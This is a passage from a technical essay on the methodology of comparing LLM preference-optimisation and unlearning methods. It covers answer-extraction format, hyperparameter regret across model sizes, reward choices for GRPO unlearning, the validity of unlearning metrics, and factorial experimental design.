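|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.7% | 62.9% | 75.8% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 18.0% | 44.3% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| DPO | 16.5% | 42.9% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | – | – | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | – | – | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SimPO | 6.9% | 40.6% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

All three training methods made the 3B model 19 to 22 points worse with lenient extraction, but two of them seemed to improve it with strict extraction. At 7B, SimPO dropped from first place to fourth of five, and the reversal between small and large models mostly disappeared. Li acknowledges that format contributes to the reversal, but still describes the result as a complete inversion driven by model size.

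Lenient extraction isn't a pure measure of ability either. SimPO's 7B score is 4.9 points lower under lenient extraction than under strict extraction, which can happen if the program picks up a stray number written after the answer. Reading a few dozen replies on which the two rules disagree would show which rule is right.

Format also undermines the attempt to separate the effects of model size and training technique. Li trained the 7B model with LoRA, which updates only a small number of added parameters, but trained most of the smaller models in full. To rule out LoRA as the cause of the reversal, Li trained the 3B model both ways and found little difference. Li called this a 2×2 factorial, but a factorial design covers every combination of its factors, and this one lacks full training at 7B, which Li's hardware could not handle. Because format dominated the scores at 3B, the similar results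 there are weak evidence that LoRA has no effect at 7B.

The training may have had little effect on MATH scores, which would explain their narrow spread more simply than Li does. The five methods scored between 26.5% and 27.0% on 5,000 problems, and each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so their order is not meaningful. Li gives no MATH score for the original model, but on three general tests the trained models' averages stayed within 0.3 points of the original's. If their MATH scores changed as little, a study can't use them to compare the methods' effects.

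### Tuned for which goal?

Researchers usually address unfair settings by tuning each method separately. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) did this for DPO and several alternatives in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They tried at least six values of β and four learning rates per method, and scored the results mainly with automated judges. After tuning, no method beat DPO. Because the tasks, models and scores were different, this supports Li's conclusion about DPO's rivals more than another set of untuned runs would.

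A controlled study also has to try the same number of settings for each method. Suppose all settings of a method are equally good and chance moves each score with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the best of 24 runs will then score about 1.9 points above the true value, and the best of 4 about 1.0 points above it. A group that tries 24 settings of its own method and 4 of a rival's can therefore report a lead of almost a point when the two methods are equally good.

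Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, measured how much is at stake within DPO alone. They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6B to 14B, with many combinations of learning rate and β, and scored them on seven fixed tests and four tests with an automated judge. One of the judged scores was Elo, a rating in which a difference of Δ points corresponds to a win probability of

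$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

At 4B parameters, the best and worst DPO settings produced models 295 Elo points apart, so the best model would win about 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. DPO with the best settings improved on the model before DPO by only 176 points, and DPO with the worst settings made that model worse, so a careless choice of settings can more than erase the gain from DPO.

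No setting was good everywhere. Mahadik and colleagues express the cost of a bad choice as regret:

$$\text{Regret}_i=\frac{Z_{max}-Z_i}{Z_{max}-Z_{min}}$$

where Z_i is the average standardized score of setting i, and Z_max and Z_min are the best and worst in the comparison. Regret is 0 for the best setting and 1 for the worst.

- **Model size.** They ranked the same nine settings at every size. Rankings correlated positively between 0.6B and 1.7B, and among the three larger models, but negatively across these two groups. At 4B, the setting that worked best at 1.7B had a regret of 1.
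- **Preference data.** They chose settings on Dolci-Instruct, a public preference dataset, and used them on UltraFeedback. Regret was 0 at 0.6B but reached 1 at both 8B and 14B, where the best of the nine settings for one dataset was the worst for the other.
- **Goal.** At 4B, the fixed tests favoured a learning rate five times as high as the judged tests did.

Shortcuts for choosing a setting were unreliable. Picking the one with the lowest DPO loss on held-out pairs gave an average regret between 0.50 and 0.62. Scores after about 30% of training were a better guide, with a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final ranking.

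These results suggest another explanation for Li's reversal. Li used one learning rate for all four model sizes, but the best rate for DPO varies with size, and it may vary differently for SimPO. The reversal could therefore have occurred because the fixed rate suited different methods at different sizes. Mahadik and colleagues trained each configuration with only one seed, so some of their reversals may be due to chance, but judges agreed closely on the rankings for every model above 0.6B.

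The goal also matters because accuracy in mathematics and a judge's preferences can move in opposite directions. *SimPO* reports that DPO raised a Mistral base model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 8.4% to 15.1% but lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 28.1% to 21.8%. ORPO reached nearly the same win rate, 14.7%, and raised GSM8K accuracy to 42.2%. A study that measured only win rate would miss the 20-point gap between the two methods on GSM8K. Li's results come from models trained and tested on mathematics, so they provide little evidence about which method produces models that people prefer to talk to.

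### Four rewards for forgetting

Unlearning researchers can run the same kind of experiment with the reward as the factor that varies. Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, did so with GRPO, which turns the reward r_i of each answer in a group into an advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s_r+0.0001}$$

Here r̄ and s_r are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If four of eight answers earn a reward of 1 and four earn 0, the advantages are about +1 and −1. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero. Training then makes the tokens in better answers more likely and the tokens in worse answers less likely. A clipping rule limits how far one update can move a token's probability, and a penalty keeps the model near its starting point.

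Balbastre and colleagues made Qwen 2.5 models unlearn ten people from the RWKU benchmark, including Bruce Lee and Karl Marx. They wanted a model that neither reveals facts about the person nor refuses, but says something useful about the wider subject. They compared four rewards:

- **Word filter.** An answer earns 1 if it contains none of a list of terms linked to the person, and 0 otherwise.
- **Word filter against refusal.** An answer that passes the filter earns 0.4, plus up to 0.6 if a classifier thinks that it isn't a refusal.
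- **Rubric.** Refusals earn 0. A language model grades the other answers, from 0 for a leak to 1 for a useful answer on the wider subject.
- **Refusal.** An answer earns the classifier's probability that it is a refusal.

They then audited the trained models on held-out prompts. A separate language model, which had no role in the training rewards, labelled each answer and could give it several labels. The table gives medians over the ten people for the 3B model.

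| Reward | Useful on the wider subject | Leaks facts in meaning | Refuses or avoids the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word filter | 60% | 33% | 73% |
| Word filter against refusal | 95% | 45% | 33% |
| Rubric | 98% | 2% | 83% |
| Refusal | 7% | 0% | 100% |

RWKU's own score, word overlap with the correct answers, barely distinguishes these outcomes because it falls whether a model refuses, changes the subject or gives the same fact in other words. It fell with all four rewards, including by 0.32 with the word filter, 0.22 with the filter against refusal and 0.26 with the refusal reward, and the results for individual people overlapped widely. The word filter looks a little better than the refusal reward by this score, but a third of the answers from the model trained with it still leaked facts.

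The same reward also produced different behavior at different model sizes. With the word filter, the 0.5B model refused or avoided the topic in 98% of its answers and leaked in 3%, while the 7B model refused or avoided it in 18% and leaked in 50%. A general conclusion about the reward based on one size would have been false for the other.

The rubric's success needs some qualification, because the models' starting point favoured it. The models originally revealed facts about the person in nearly every answer. If only 1% of answers avoid this, a group of eight contains at least one that does about 8% of the time, so GRPO seldom has anything to reinforce. No 7B model learned from the rubric reward in this state. Balbastre and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned the models on useful answers about wider subjects, and stopped when more than 10% of sampled answers earned the rubric's full reward.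 So all the audited models in the table had already practised what the rubric rewards, and Balbastre and colleagues acknowledge that this starting point wasn't neutral.

The experiments also used only one training run for each person and reward, so the spread in the results shows variation between people, not between random seeds. The audit depends on labels from a language model. But the difference between 2% and 33% leakage is far larger than the differences reported in RWKU, and an evaluator can check it by reading the answers.

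### Testing the scores themselves

When a benchmark and an audit disagree, a researcher needs cases with a known answer. Dorna and colleagues created such cases by training 60 models, some with TOFU's forget-set facts and some without, and used them to test 12 scores. Some models learned the facts as questions and answers, others as biographies or paraphrases, so a score had to detect knowledge that a model had learned in another form. The second column of the table gives each score's AUC for distinguishing the two groups. The third shows how stable a low score was after the researchers rounded the unlearned models' parameters to 4 bits, a common way to save memory that can't add knowledge. A value of 1 means that the signs of knowledge did not increase after rounding.

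| Score | AUC | Stability under rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Membership inference from the loss | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 |

Extraction strength measures how little of an answer the model must be given before it completes the rest word for word. It ranked first when Dorna and colleagues combined these two tests with their relearning test, but the differences at the top of the AUC column are small. With 30 models in each group, an AUC of 0.92 has a standard error of about 0.04 even if the models are independent. All the models were versions of Llama 3.2 1B.

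The models used as known cases also differ from models that have undergone unlearning. Those without the knowledge had never had it, and nobody had tried to remove it from those that did. A score could separate these two groups perfectly and still fail to detect knowledge that an unlearning method has hidden. The rounding and relearning tests only partly address this problem.

Even with good scores, researchers must still decide how to combine them. Dorna and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods on TOFU and gave each the same 27 tuning trials. They ranked the methods by the harmonic mean of three scores: forgetting, privacy (whether a membership inference attack gives similar results on the model and a retain model) and usefulness.

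| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Usefulness | Harmonic mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.59 |

The last column is calculated from their grades and moves gradient difference from last place among the eight methods to second. The method's very low privacy grade pulls down its harmonic mean. It received that grade because it suppressed the answers far below a retain model's level. The tuning trials chose settings by forgetting and usefulness alone, because grading privacy requires a retain model, which a company wouldn't have. The final ranking therefore depends heavily on privacy, which none of the methods had been tuned for. Dorna and colleagues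 warn that different ranking schemes give very different orders.

### Eight combinations

Even a perfectly run comparison cannot reveal interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another, if it varies only one factor. Suppose researchers want to know whether method A is better than method B, and whether that depends on the labels (original or cleaned), the difficulty of the pairs (large or small reward gap) and the judge. The table gives invented values for A's lead over B, in percentage points.

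| Training pairs | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, original labels | +3 | +3 |
| Easy, cleaned labels | +3 | +3 |
| Hard, original labels | +3 | +3 |
| Hard, cleaned labels | +3 | −3 |

This could happen if B learns fine distinctions from hard pairs once their labels are corrected, and only judge 2 can recognise those distinctions. Researchers who start with easy pairs, original labels and judge 1, then change one factor at a time, will find B 3 points behind in every test and conclude that none of the three factors matters. Only a 2×2×2 factorial design, which tests all eight combinations, includes the one where B wins, with hard pairs, corrected labels and judge 2.

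Such a design requires fewer training runs than it seems, because both judges can grade the same trained models. Two methods, two kinds of label, two levels of difficulty and five seeds require 40 training runs, and having two judges grade each one makes 80 evaluations. To tune the methods fairly, researchers might try nine settings for each of the eight pairings of method and training data, which adds 72 runs, for a total of 112. Running everything at three model sizes takes 336 runs, more than Li's whole study.

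Precision is the harder problem. If runs vary as much as Li's DPO runs did, with a standard deviation of 2.27 points, then for a single judge the standard error is 0.7 points for A's average lead over B, 1.4 points for the change in that lead between easy and hard pairs, and 2.9 points for the effect of cleaning on that change. To have an 80% chance of being detected, these effects must be about 2, 4 and 8 points respectively. Forty runs can therefore detect a moderate overall lead, but they would probably miss the kind of interaction that reverses it.

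A factorial design can't separate the effects of properties that vary together within one factor. In the study of easy and hard pairs with an oracle, for instance, pairs with a wide reward gap could also have higher-quality chosen answers. Developers also can't assume that the rankings hold for models much larger than those tested. The largest model in any of these controlled comparisons has 14 billion parameters, and several rankings changed between 1.5 and 7 billion.

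Adding seeds and combinations also can't correct a score that measures the wrong thing. If both judges give long answers higher scores, the method that produces them will have an advantage in all 80 evaluations, and if a program misreads the answer format, the error will recur with every seed. For unlearning, researchers can look for such errors using models whose knowledge they control, such as a retain model. Alignment has no equivalent, so the closest substitute is to have people grade a random sample of the same answers without knowing which method produced them.
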